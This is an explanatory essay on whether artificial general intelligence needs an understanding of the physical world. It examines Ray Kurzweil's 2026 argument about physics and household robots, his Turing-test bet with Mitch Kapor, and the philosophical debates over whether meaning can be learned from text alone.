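# Does artificial general intelligence require an understanding of the physical world? Kurzweil's argument and its rivals

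## What does it mean to say that AI must understand the physical world?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the full range of tasks. Researchers disagree about when it will be built, partly because they disagree about whether it must understand the physical world. The systems behind most of the progress of the 2020s learned mainly from text. Some scientists and forecasters think such systems will fall short of general intelligence until they understand how objects behave or can work with hands. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil took this kind of view in June 2026, naming a real understanding of physics and affordable household robots as the two things AI still needs. Others think text, or text plus pictures, may be enough.

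"Understanding the physical world" covers several abilities, and a household chore helps distinguish them. Suppose someone has to clear the table after dinner. The table holds a stack of greasy plates with a knife across the top one, a half-full wine glass near the edge, and a serving dish with a fork hidden behind it.

Clearing a table requires knowing facts about dishes: china breaks, leftovers go in the fridge, and a cast-iron pot may still be hot. It also requires predicting what will happen on this particular table, such as whether the stack will hit the glass if it slides left, or whether the knife will fall when the plate tilts. Finally, it requires moving a hand well enough to lift a wine glass by the stem without dropping or snapping it. People do all of this at once and rarely notice that these are separate abilities. But a person with two broken arms still knows the facts and can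 make the predictions, while a factory arm that moves identical plates along a fixed line can do almost nothing except lift.

Critics of language models often have different parts of understanding the physical world in mind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman tackles AI's missing link*, a Fortune article about a Goldman Sachs report, wrote that today's AI can explain that a dropped glass will shatter but has no internal sense of its weight or trajectory. This criticism concerns prediction, or possibly sensation, which is a separate ability. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, focused on manual skill, contrasting knowing every sentence ever written about chopsticks with being able to feed yourself.

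### How developers train the models

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turn an input text into a prediction. Developers start with pretraining, in which they split an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the network assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over all the tokens wₜ in the text.

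A model completing the words "she knocked the glass off the table and it" will predict the next word better if its weights favor "shattered" over "evaporated", and nobody has to write in a rule about glass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for policymakers, reports that this stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write that models learn a great deal about language and the world from predicting the next word. They add that contact with real things, or with other kinds of data, could make the models even more powerful.

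Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives an example in which a base model is asked for the capital of France. It may respond with a question about the capital of Germany, since a list of quiz questions would continue that way. Developers turn the base model into an assistant in roughly three ways. They give it good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning). They reward the answers that people prefer, usually through a second network that has learned to predict those preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They also reward correct answers to problems where a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code that has to pass tests (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

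According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from these later stages and from letting models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Checkable rewards suit desk work particularly well because a program can test code in seconds, whereas testing whether a system can clear a table requires a real table or a good enough simulator.

The picture of a machine that has only ever read is out of date, though. Most leading systems are now multimodal models, which learn from images, sound or video as well as text. How far this goes varies by company:

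- OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the audio and video went in as transcripts, captions or metadata, so part of the "video" was text after all.
- Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes text, images, audio, and video as sequences of frames.
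- Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives text and more than a billion images, and marks video and audio as not applicable.

The form that all three companies filled in also has a row for other kinds of data, where a robot's touch or force readings would presumably go. OpenAI and Anthropic both marked it not applicable. Companies that build robots tend to treat them as a separate product line. Google DeepMind's index of *Model cards*, for instance, lists its robotics models apart from the main Gemini models. So a leading general model has probably been trained on photographs, and perhaps video, of many dinner tables, but has never physically pushed an object off one.

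### Grounding, causes and world models

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for, through perception, action or some other causal link. A person's word "glass" is connected to glasses because the person has seen them and drunk from them. In a system that has only text, "glass" is connected to words such as "brittle" and "transparent", which are connected to more words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked how a system that manipulates symbols by rule could connect them to anything outside itself. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models bypass the problem by relying on texts whose human writers had already grounded the words.

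A causal model represents what affects what, and can be used to work out the results of an action. Such an action is called an intervention, which means setting a variable instead of just observing its value. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when we observe X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when we bring X about.

The two can differ a lot. Imagine a family that keeps notes on 100 dinners. A small child is at half of them, and tends to leave a glass near the edge of the table and to knock things over.

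| Dinners | Number | Glass breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Child present, glass near edge | 40 | 12 |
| Child present, glass in middle | 10 | 1 |
| No child, glass near edge | 10 | 1 |
| No child, glass in middle | 40 | 0 |

Someone who only observes will see that a glass near the edge breaks at 13 of 50 dinners, or 26%, compared with 2% for a glass in the middle. But suppose the parents put the glass near the edge every night, whoever is eating. The child is there half the time, so the expected rate is ½ × 30% + ½ × 10% = 20%. If they always put it in the middle, the rate is ½ × 10% + ½ × 0% = 5%. Moving the glass from the middle to the edge therefore raises the rate by 15 percentage points. The raw difference is 24 points because the child's presence makes both edge placement and breakage more likely. The general rule is P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z), summed over the values of the common cause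 Z. Applying it requires knowing that the child is a common cause and that there are no others, which a causal model specifies but the table of counts does not.

A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry small models of the world in their heads and use them to try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that there is still no agreed definition. The team's account starts from an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. The agent holds a belief about what is hidden (there may be a fork behind the serving dish), picks an action a in a state s, and needs an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the state s′ comes next. The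 team also requires a useful world model to predict the effects of interventions, as well as which observations occur together. This makes it a causal model, which a model that only predicts the next frames of a film need not be.

*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) divides understanding the physical world into perceiving the present state and predicting the next one, and either can fail. A robot that mistakes a full glass for an empty one will spill the wine even if it models liquids perfectly, while one that sees the wine clearly may still fail to predict that tilting the glass will spill it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also warns that plausible video does not show that a model has captured the effects of actions. A video generator might produce a convincing film of a hand clearing a table, but testing whether it has captured those effects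 would require making the hand push harder and checking that the film changes correctly.

Intuitive physics is the set of everyday expectations people have about objects. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) lists the main ones and the infant studies behind each. For example, people expect a fork hidden behind a dish to still exist (permanence), a glass pushed past the edge of a table to fall (support), and a plate not to sink through the table (solidity). One prominent theory, which *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) summarizes, is that people get these expectations by running rough simulations in a mental "physics engine".

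Infants can't report what they expect, so psychologists show them possible and impossible events and time how long they look. A longer look suggests surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that researchers now test video models in a similar way, by computing how far each frame departs from the model's prediction. These tests measure expectations about physical events rather than knowledge of school physics. A student can use a formula to calculate that a glass falling from a 75-centimeter table lands after about 0.4 seconds at nearly 4 meters per second. An infant can't do that calculation but still expects the glass to fall, and in principle a machine could have the formula without the expectation.

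### Four claims that people run together

Here "understanding" means being able to predict what ordinary objects will do, including after someone acts on them. This is the middle part of the dinner-table job, and researchers can test for it. The definition leaves open whether a machine feels the weight of a glass.

- **(a)** Text alone cannot yield an understanding of the physical world.
- **(b)** Current models lack that understanding.
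- **(c)** General intelligence requires it.
- **(d)** General intelligence requires a body.

People who believe one of these often believe the others, but none of the four follows from any other.

Claim (a) could be true and (b) false, if images and video have supplied what text could not. Claim (a) could also be false and (b) true, if human writing contains everything a system needs to work out how glasses fall but current training methods fail to extract it. Claim (a) is hard to test on today's leading models, because a model trained on photographs that does well may have learned what it needed from the photographs rather than from text.

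Claim (b) could be true and (c) false, particularly if only cognitive tasks count, meaning tasks that a person could do through a computer. A system might prove theorems and draft contracts without being able to work out where the fork went. It's less clear that it could do *all* cognitive work. Designing a kitchen is a cognitive task, and so is judging an insurance claim about a broken table, so (c) may be true even under a definition that excludes chores. It could also be that (c) is true and (b) is false, in which case AI has already met the requirement.

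A person paralyzed from the neck down can tell a helper which plate to lift first, which suggests that (c) could hold without (d). A defender of (d) might reply that most such people spent years handling objects before they lost the ability. That reply shows that (d) has two readings, which call for different evidence: a system might need a body to learn, or it might need one to do the work that counts as general. (d) could also hold without (c). If chores count, an AGI needs some kind of hands, but a robot might clear tables by imitating thousands of human demonstrations while predicting very little. Many current robot models work roughly this way, mapping what the robot sees and the instruction it has received to a movement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they still do badly with unusual object shapes and unexpected events, so imitation alone probably wouldn't be enough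 for a robot to work in a wide range of kitchens, though nothing rules this out in principle.

Public arguments tend to shift from one of these claims to another. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) reported a January 2026 talk by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found a company that builds world models. LeCun said that current systems can pass the bar exam but don't really deal with the real world, which is claim (b). He also said that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence, a claim that depends on both (a) and (c). As evidence, he pointed to the absence of domestic robots. But a robot can fail to clear a table because it predicts badly or because its fingers are clumsy, and only bad prediction would support (b).

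Thorbecke quoted analysts at Korea Investment & Securities who called human-like dexterity the final component of AGI. This is (d), which is compatible with any view about text. Kahn reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI by the full set of human *cognitive* capabilities. By that definition, an AI wouldn't need hands to qualify as AGI, though it might still need to understand the physical world.

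The claims matter for forecasts because most of the striking evidence of progress comes from tasks in text, code or mathematics. If (b) and (c) are both true, success at those tasks is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since AGI would also require an ability that they mostly don't measure. A forecaster would then have to track physical prediction separately, and it might improve at quite a different pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear how far gains will carry over to domains with less training data and no easy way to grade performance. If either (b) or (c) is false, those tasks are a better guide, though someone who accepts (d) would still want to look at robots.

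At Davos, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted "Nobel-level" scientific research in multiple fields within two years, while Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. Both could be right. Amodei was forecasting research, and how much we could learn about AGI from a research breakthrough depends largely on (b) and (c).

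## What exactly is Kurzweil's argument, and does it fit what he said before?

Ray Kurzweil has worked on AI for more than sixty years, and since 1999 he has predicted that it will reach human level by 2029. He made his argument about physics and robots in episode 261 of *Moonshots*, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, released on 3 June 2026. Asked whether AGI would need another breakthrough, he named two gaps.

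The first gap is physics. Kurzweil said that AI infers physics "from the wording", meaning from what people have written about objects, and doesn't know how things would interact. The second is a robot that can do ordinary chores. His example was clearing up after dinner, which he said no robot can do "at any price". Such a robot would also have to cost far less than $100,000. He expects both gaps to close by about 2029, and he thinks the work needed to close them is already known. (Software produced the published transcript and credited some lines to the wrong speaker, so anyone who needs his exact words should check the recording.)

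Kurzweil's answer to the question about a breakthrough was therefore closer to "no" than "yes". He was explaining why AGI isn't here yet, and he thinks it is about three years away. Yann LeCun also points to the absence of domestic robots, but concludes that training on text will never lead to human-level intelligence. The same observation can support either forecast, depending on how hard one thinks the missing part is.

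Kurzweil, who works at Google, also mentioned a project there, and it isn't clear which one. An obvious candidate is Gemini Omni, which Google unveiled on 19 May 2026, two weeks before the episode came out. But the conversation probably took place before the unveiling. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, an issue of Diamandis's Metatrends newsletter, advertised a five-hour session with Kurzweil and the podcast's hosts at MIT on 4 May, and the episode looks like a recording of it. Kurzweil might have known about Gemini Omni before the public did, or he might have meant something older, such as Google DeepMind's Genie models, which generate simulated environments that a user can move around in.

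Kurzweil described the first gap using the word "interact", which doesn't necessarily imply *causal* understanding. It could mean only predicting what usually happens when a sliding plate meets a glass, without being able to work out the results of an intervention. He may well have meant both, since a robot that clears tables has to choose its actions, but he didn't say so.

### The argument in steps

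Written out in full, with the parts he left unsaid, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AGI can do what people can do, including ordinary physical chores.
2. Current AI has inferred its physics from text and doesn't know how objects would interact.
3. Doing what people can do requires knowing how objects would interact.
4. No robot can clear up after dinner, whatever it costs.
5. A robot that can do so must also be affordable, at far less than $100,000.
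6. So AGI is not here yet.
7. The work needed to close both gaps is known and will be done by about 2029.
8. So AGI will arrive in about 2029.

Kurzweil stated 2, 4, 5 and 7 more or less directly. He also needs 1 and 3, because without them the two gaps would be shortcomings of AI that had nothing to do with AGI.

Two separate arguments lead to step 6, one about chores (1 and 4) and one about physics (2 and 3). Someone who thinks an AGI needs no hands can reject the first and still accept the second. Neither depends on premise 5, which concerns price. That premise makes no difference while no robot can do the job at any price, but it will start to matter when somebody builds a robot that clears tables perfectly well and sells it for $300,000. By Kurzweil's standard, AGI would then still be missing something, even though lowering the price would not make the robot any smarter.

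Of the four claims set out earlier, Kurzweil is committed to (b), that current models lack an understanding of the physical world, and (c), that general intelligence requires it. He accepts (d) in one of its two senses, since he thinks an AGI needs a body to do some of the work that counts, but he didn't say that it needs one to learn. His position on (a), whether text could ever be enough, is unclear. He said that AI infers physics from the wording and that the result falls short, but he could still think that a better learner could get more out of the same words.

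Another problem with the step from 7 to 8 is that it assumes nothing else is missing. In a 2025 interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*), Kurzweil gave a different example of something AI couldn't quite do yet: maintain a consistent personality. He may think developers have since solved this, or he may just mention whichever shortcoming comes to mind. If he does the latter, his list of two shortcomings is incomplete, and fixing both would not guarantee AGI.

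It's also unclear whether Kurzweil has found two gaps or one. If robots fail at chores mainly because they predict badly, a better understanding of physics would fix most of the robot problem, leaving only the cost. He listed the two gaps separately, which suggests that he also blames the hardware, but he gave the same date for both.

### Does it fit his definitions of AGI?

In the same answer, Kurzweil said that language models understand nearly everything. This is compatible with his claim that they don't know how objects interact if he was counting subjects, since a model can discuss law, chemistry and Portuguese poetry, and the behavior of objects is only one exception among many subjects. The two remarks are harder to reconcile if he was counting tasks, because cooking, nursing, plumbing and most other work done by hand depend on how objects behave. He may also have meant that the models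 know facts, rather than that they can make predictions.

His definition of AGI is harder to reconcile with the robot. In June 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims that AGI is near, suggested that Kurzweil had pushed back his predicted date for AGI. In a correction that Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil wrote that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction, and that AGI was "still defined as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can". He added that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher bar than AGI and might take longer.

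Clearing a table is not a cognitive task in the usual sense. By the 2024 definition, a system with no robot attached could be an AGI, so premise 1 would be false. The physics gap might still keep a system from being an AGI, because much desk work depends on knowing how objects behave.

Kurzweil's other definitions of AGI vary a good deal, though. LifeArchitect's collection of transcripts, *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), includes a conversation with Diamandis from October 2024, four months after the email. In it, Kurzweil said that AI would match or beat any human at anything that human can do. Taken literally, this includes doing chores and matching the best poets. In the interview that TWiT reprinted, he said that an AGI would do what an expert in every field can do, all at once. He also called passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, "the same prediction"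 as AGI.

| Date | What the machine must do by 2029 | Are chores included? |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Pass as human in long text conversations | No |
| June 2024 | Any cognitive task an educated human can do | No |
| October 2024 | Anything any human can do | Yes, if taken literally |
| 2025 | What experts in every field can do, all at once | Unclear |
| June 2026 | Also know how objects interact, and do chores at an affordable price | Yes |

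So the household robot is new compared with the June 2024 email, but less new compared with what he said that October. The simplest explanation is that Kurzweil has a broad idea of human-level AI and describes it differently depending on the question. The email answered a question about poets, and he may not have been thinking about dishes when he wrote "cognitive".

Kurzweil has given the same year, 2029, for a text conversation, for the work of an educated person, for expertise in every field and now for an affordable domestic robot. Some of these are harder than others. He could reply that 2029 is a deadline and that he expects the easier targets to be met sooner. Some of his remarks support this. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, a summary of what appears to be a *Moonshots* episode from January 2026, quotes him as saying that people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028 and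 that everyone would accept it by 2029. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil Predicts AI Will Change Humanity Completely by 2030* (2026), posted twelve days after the June episode, promotes another interview in which he explains why 2029 now looks increasingly conservative. But 2029 could be conservative for expert-level conversation and still be optimistic for a domestic robot.

Kurzweil's earlier dates for robots are hard to establish. TeamDay's list of insights from the January conversation includes robots that do dishes by 2026 or 2027, but it doesn't attribute the prediction to anyone, and one of the hosts may have made it. If Kurzweil made it, his forecast slipped by two or three years in about five months.

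Kurzweil has long known that ordinary physical skills are a problem for machines, and his current point about dinner plates is much the same as one he made twenty years ago. Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, took notes on a talk in which he argued that AI would pass the Turing test within 25 years. Under the heading "Children still exceed the machines", they recorded that he credited his mentor Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, with the point that nobody could yet tell a machine to tie shoelaces.

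### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002, Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity. The main objection to Kurzweil's forecast at the time was that a machine can't learn about the physical world from books.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out rules for a test much stricter than a quick chat. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text only for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil was also strict in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene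 Goostman had supposedly passed the test. He found it lacking and posted his own conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, gave several reasons for doubt, among them that computers lack emotions and consciousness. His argument about knowledge is the one that bears on physics. He argued that people learn mainly by experience and that book learning only adds to this. Most of what they know about physical, perceptual and emotional matters is tacit, so nobody has written it down. Kurzweil planned to give his machine knowledge by having it read scanned books. Kapor concluded that the machine would lack most of what people know, and that a clever judge could expose it by asking about ordinary human experience.

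Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called this the most compelling argument Kapor had offered, and agreed that most experience is not book learning. But he denied that machines would be limited to books. He wrote that they would have bodies in both real and virtual reality, and would learn by dealing directly with people and by observing a massive quantity of human interaction over the web. The last prediction was a fairly good guess about training on video, although observing people is different from interacting with them.

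Kurzweil had already granted the principle in 2002, when he answered Kapor by describing machines with bodies. When he said in June 2026 that AI gets its physics "from the wording", he was conceding only something about the order of events. The systems that arrived first learned mainly by reading, and by his own account they have the weakness that Kapor said a reading machine would have.

Kurzweil has not conceded that the weakness is permanent or that fixing it will take until after 2029. He also has not accepted Kapor's view that a machine needs human feelings or awareness. In his 2002 reply, he set aside the question of whether a machine would really be conscious, because the Turing test measures performance.

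He hasn't conceded the bet either, and the June argument gives him little reason to. The judges will never see a robot, and though they could ask what happens to the glasses if someone yanks the tablecloth, the computer only has to answer as well as a person would. Kapor predicted that missing experience would show up *in conversation*. If Kurzweil is right that language models understand nearly everything, they converse better than Kapor expected of a machine that learned by reading, and what they lack shows up mainly when they have to move something. That would mean either that conversation needs less tacit knowledge than Kapor thought or that people have written more of it down.

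In 2025 Kurzweil treated the bet and AGI as one prediction. Now that he has added the household robot to his standard for AGI, a computer could win him the bet in 2029 without meeting that standard.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his confidence about 2029 on the law of accelerating returns, a theory he introduced in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He argues that change in evolutionary systems, including technology, tends to speed up exponentially. When one technology approaches its limits, people invent another that gets past them. His main example is computing, where engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, while the cost of a calculation kept falling.

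In his reply to Kapor, Kurzweil wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the next thirty years will bring as much progress as 140 years at today's rate (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 8 = 140). This calculation applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 100 years. Either way, if the doubling holds, a person who extends the recent past in a straight line will badly underestimate future progress.

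The doubling is best documented for the amount of computation a dollar buys. In the interview reprinted by TWiT, Kurzweil said that a computer from 1939 did 0.000007 calculations per second per constant dollar and that a recent Nvidia chip does half a trillion. He put the increase at 75 quadrillion-fold, or about 56 doublings in roughly 85 years, one every 18 months. To get a date for human-level AI from a trend like this, he needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed. In the 1999 book he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He then estimated when that much computing would become cheap, and allowed time for the software.

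This calculation doesn't address how a machine learns what plates do. Kurzweil told TWiT that computation is a "necessary capability" for language models, and that better software matters too. That seems right, and cheaper computation would help with physics, since developers could train on far more video or let a model practice in simulation millions of times. But a forecast of cheap computing is only about when people will be able to afford such training, not whether it will produce the missing understanding. For that, Kurzweil has to rely on the other half of the law, that people find a way around each barrier. That half includes no numbers, so he can't use it to predict a year.

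The robot is a harder case, because much of its cost is in motors, gears, hands and batteries. Kurzweil offered an answer in a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*. He said that AI was about to leap from the digital to the physical world. As it spreads, he argued, the value of every product will come from the information it contains, as happened when music moved from records to data files. He said that information technology gets 50% cheaper each year, and that housing, clothing and everything else eventually will too.

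Suppose a capable household robot costs $100,000 today, with $40,000 for computing and software and $60,000 for the body. (These figures are invented.) If the whole robot halves in price every year, it will cost $12,500 in three years. If only the computing and software do, they will fall to $5,000, but the robot will still cost $65,000.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Kurzweil said in his talk that the cost of solar cells per watt has fallen 99.7% since 1975. That is only about 11% a year, even though solar cells are a famous success among manufactured goods. At that rate the robot's body would cost around $42,000 after three years, and the whole robot about $47,000. That might count as "far less than $100,000", but the calculation assumes that the capable robot already exists, and Kurzweil says that it doesn't.

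Kurzweil's record gives some reason to treat his predictions about physical products separately. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his own predictions and judged 86% of them correct. Outside assessors were much harsher about his predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The failures included a fully convincing artificial sense of touch, which he had expected to be widely available by 2019, and three-dimensional phone calls so realistic that a caller might seem to be in the room. Both needed faster chips and new equipment that people would wear or sit inside. The household robot he now expects by 2029 also needs new equipment as well as faster chips.

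## Can a system learn what physical things are like from text alone?

Mitch Kapor argued that a machine that learned from books would miss most of what people know, because nobody has written it down. Some philosophers and linguists go further and argue that text wouldn't be enough even if people had written everything down. If they are right, claim (a) is true, and training on more text will not help.

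### The dictionary and the octopus

The argument goes back to 1990, when Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words. If the learner already speaks another language, the task is very hard but perhaps possible. Codebreakers have done something like it with ancient scripts, though Harnad thought they succeeded only because they already had a language and experience of the world. He thought the task was impossible for a learner with no language at all, whom he compared to a computer program that only manipulates symbols.

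In Harnad's solution, a system must first learn some words through its senses, but it can then learn a great deal from text. A system that has learned from its senses to recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes". In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad called learning through the senses direct grounding and learning from words indirect grounding.

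Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied this worry to language models. They distinguished form, the marks or sounds that anyone can observe, from meaning. They defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out i from e. Text contains many examples of e and none of i, so they concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn how the two go together, however much text it is trained on.

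They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

At first A doesn't notice that the octopus is replying in B's place, because small talk only has to be coherent. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies with something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks. She begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to tell her.

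The first claim in the octopus argument is that the behavior of a system trained only on form will eventually reveal its lack of understanding, particularly when someone needs help with physical objects. The second is that the octopus wouldn't understand what its own messages mean even if they were perfect.

The claim about behavior seemed plausible at the time. When Bender and Koller told the language model GPT-2 about the bear and the sticks, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But three years later, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus also had less to learn from, since it had read only two castaways' messages, whereas large language models are trained on text that includes engineering manuals and advice about bears.

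Bender and Koller answered that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly say new things and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus can only memorize. A system that had worked out from text how ropes and levers behave could answer questions it had never seen.

The claim about meaning is harder to refute, but it matters less if understanding the physical world means predicting what objects will do. A system might be unable to recover anyone's intentions and still predict that a catapult with a slack rope won't throw far. Bender and Koller also limited their claim to systems trained on form alone. They accepted that a model might learn meaning from text paired with photographs, so their argument doesn't cover today's multimodal models.

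### What an ideal reader could work out

Bender and Koller's second example was about computer code. They argued that a model couldn't learn to run a Java program if it read all the Java programs on the website GitHub but never saw what any of them does when it runs. Critics replied that code often contains tests, such as a line asserting that 2 + 2 equals 4. Programmers write assertions they expect to be true, so the text contains clues about what the expressions mean.

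Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much an ideal learner could learn from such clues. The learner can query an "oracle" that always correctly reports whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must label each expression after finitely many queries. It succeeds if the labels, together with the context, are always enough to tell whether two expressions have the same value there.

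They proved two results. The first is that the learner can always succeed if every expression in the language has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. To label "2 + 2", it goes through every possible string in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals "2 + 2", and stops at the first match. The label is that match's position in the list. The search always ends, because "2 + 2" is itself on the list. "1 + 3" gets the same label, because its first match is the same string.

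The second result covers languages in which the value of an expression can depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages that differ only in a secret number m, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether some number n is less than m, and the learner must work out when this check gives the same value as the word "True". Suppose the learner asks about values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always "same". Then m could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the check fails at n = 1,001. The learner can ask about larger numbers, but any finite set of questions leaves the same doubt, so no method works for the whole family.

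This proves that the task is impossible, but only under the strict standard that the learner never makes a mistake, however large n gets. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million. Merrill and colleagues said that they had proved nothing about natural languages, though they expected those to be harder than code. The word "that", for example, may refer to something in the room that the text never mentions.

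A more basic problem with using the second result to support claim (a) is that the difficulty isn't specific to text. Someone who ran the programs for every n up to 1,000 wouldn't know what happens at 1,001 either, and a person who has put fifty plates on a shelf doesn't know for certain that it will hold fifty-one. The theorem shows that finite evidence can leave a question open, and this is also true of evidence from looking and touching.

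The first result is also limited, because the successful learner knows that "2 + 2" and "4" match but not what four plates look like. Harnad's dictionary reader could learn such matches from the dictionary alone.

### Text as a record of other people's experience

The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that a mind needs senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything. He sees no good reason why it couldn't do arithmetic or prove that there are infinitely many primes. In his view, it could also think about causes and laws, and form hypotheses about a world outside itself.

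He then gives this thinker the ability to read and write. Like most people who think about Barack Obama, it has never met him, but it can now think about him, and about water, because the words it reads have a causal history that goes back to Obama and to water.

Chalmers accepts that the thinker would miss some things. It couldn't fully grasp what "red" or "loud" means, or concepts of bodily action such as walking and dancing, and it wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. It might understand space mathematically without having the idea of space that people get from seeing it. What it could know is mostly *structure*: how things relate to one another, and what causes what. (He is arguing about what is possible in principle, and doesn't claim that today's language models think.)

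Physical prediction depends mostly on structure. To work out where a falling glass will land, a system needs to know positions, speeds and the laws of motion, but not what glass feels like. So if Chalmers is right, most of what text can't convey is unnecessary for prediction, though some of it matters a lot for picking up the glass.

Coelho Mollo and Millière deal with Harnad's problem more directly. They point out that connecting the word "glass" to a picture of a glass doesn't solve it, because we can then ask what connects the picture to real glasses. A representation of any kind needs some link to the world itself. Drawing on philosophers' theories of how thoughts come to be about things, they suggest that the link has two parts:

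- **Information.** What happens inside the system has to depend on the thing through some chain of causes, as smoke depends on fire, and the system has to make use of this.
- **History.** Evolution or learning has to have given the internal state the job of tracking that thing, so that it can get it wrong. For example, some cells in the visual cortex have the job of detecting edges, because detecting edges helped animals survive.

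They conclude that some models trained only on text can meet both conditions, especially after training on human feedback. People reward answers partly for being true, which gives the model's internal states a function that concerns the world as well as the next word. They also conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this link.

Their reply to the octopus is another thought experiment. Suppose a brain implant, which they call a sensorigraph, records everything a person sees, hears and feels, and every movement they make. Engineers collect these recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would learn a huge amount about how objects behave, but only from people's records of touching them, as a language model does.

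Text contains far less information than those recordings, but the difference is one of degree. People who have seen dropped glasses break write about it, and a reader who has never seen a glass can learn this from them. The reader can also learn regularities that no single writer noticed. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers gave GPT-3 a few color names with the numerical codes that screens use to display them, then asked for the codes of other colors. It did well, although it had never seen a color. Evidently, how people talk about colors reveals a lot about how the colors are related.

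Benjamin Spiegel, then a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, thinks text leaves out too much for a system to learn what physical things are like from it alone. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he contrasts the physical world with the board game Othello. A list of moves determines where every piece is, so a system that reads the moves can reconstruct the board. We have no reason to think that a verbal description determines the state of a kitchen. He adds that Othello, unlike washing dishes, can be done with pen and paper.

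The last point confuses knowing about the physical world with acting in it. An engineer can work out on paper whether a stack of plates will tip over, even though washing them takes more than pen and paper. The point about incomplete descriptions is much stronger. "The table is covered in dirty dishes" is true of countless tables, and a reader can't tell from it which glass is about to fall.

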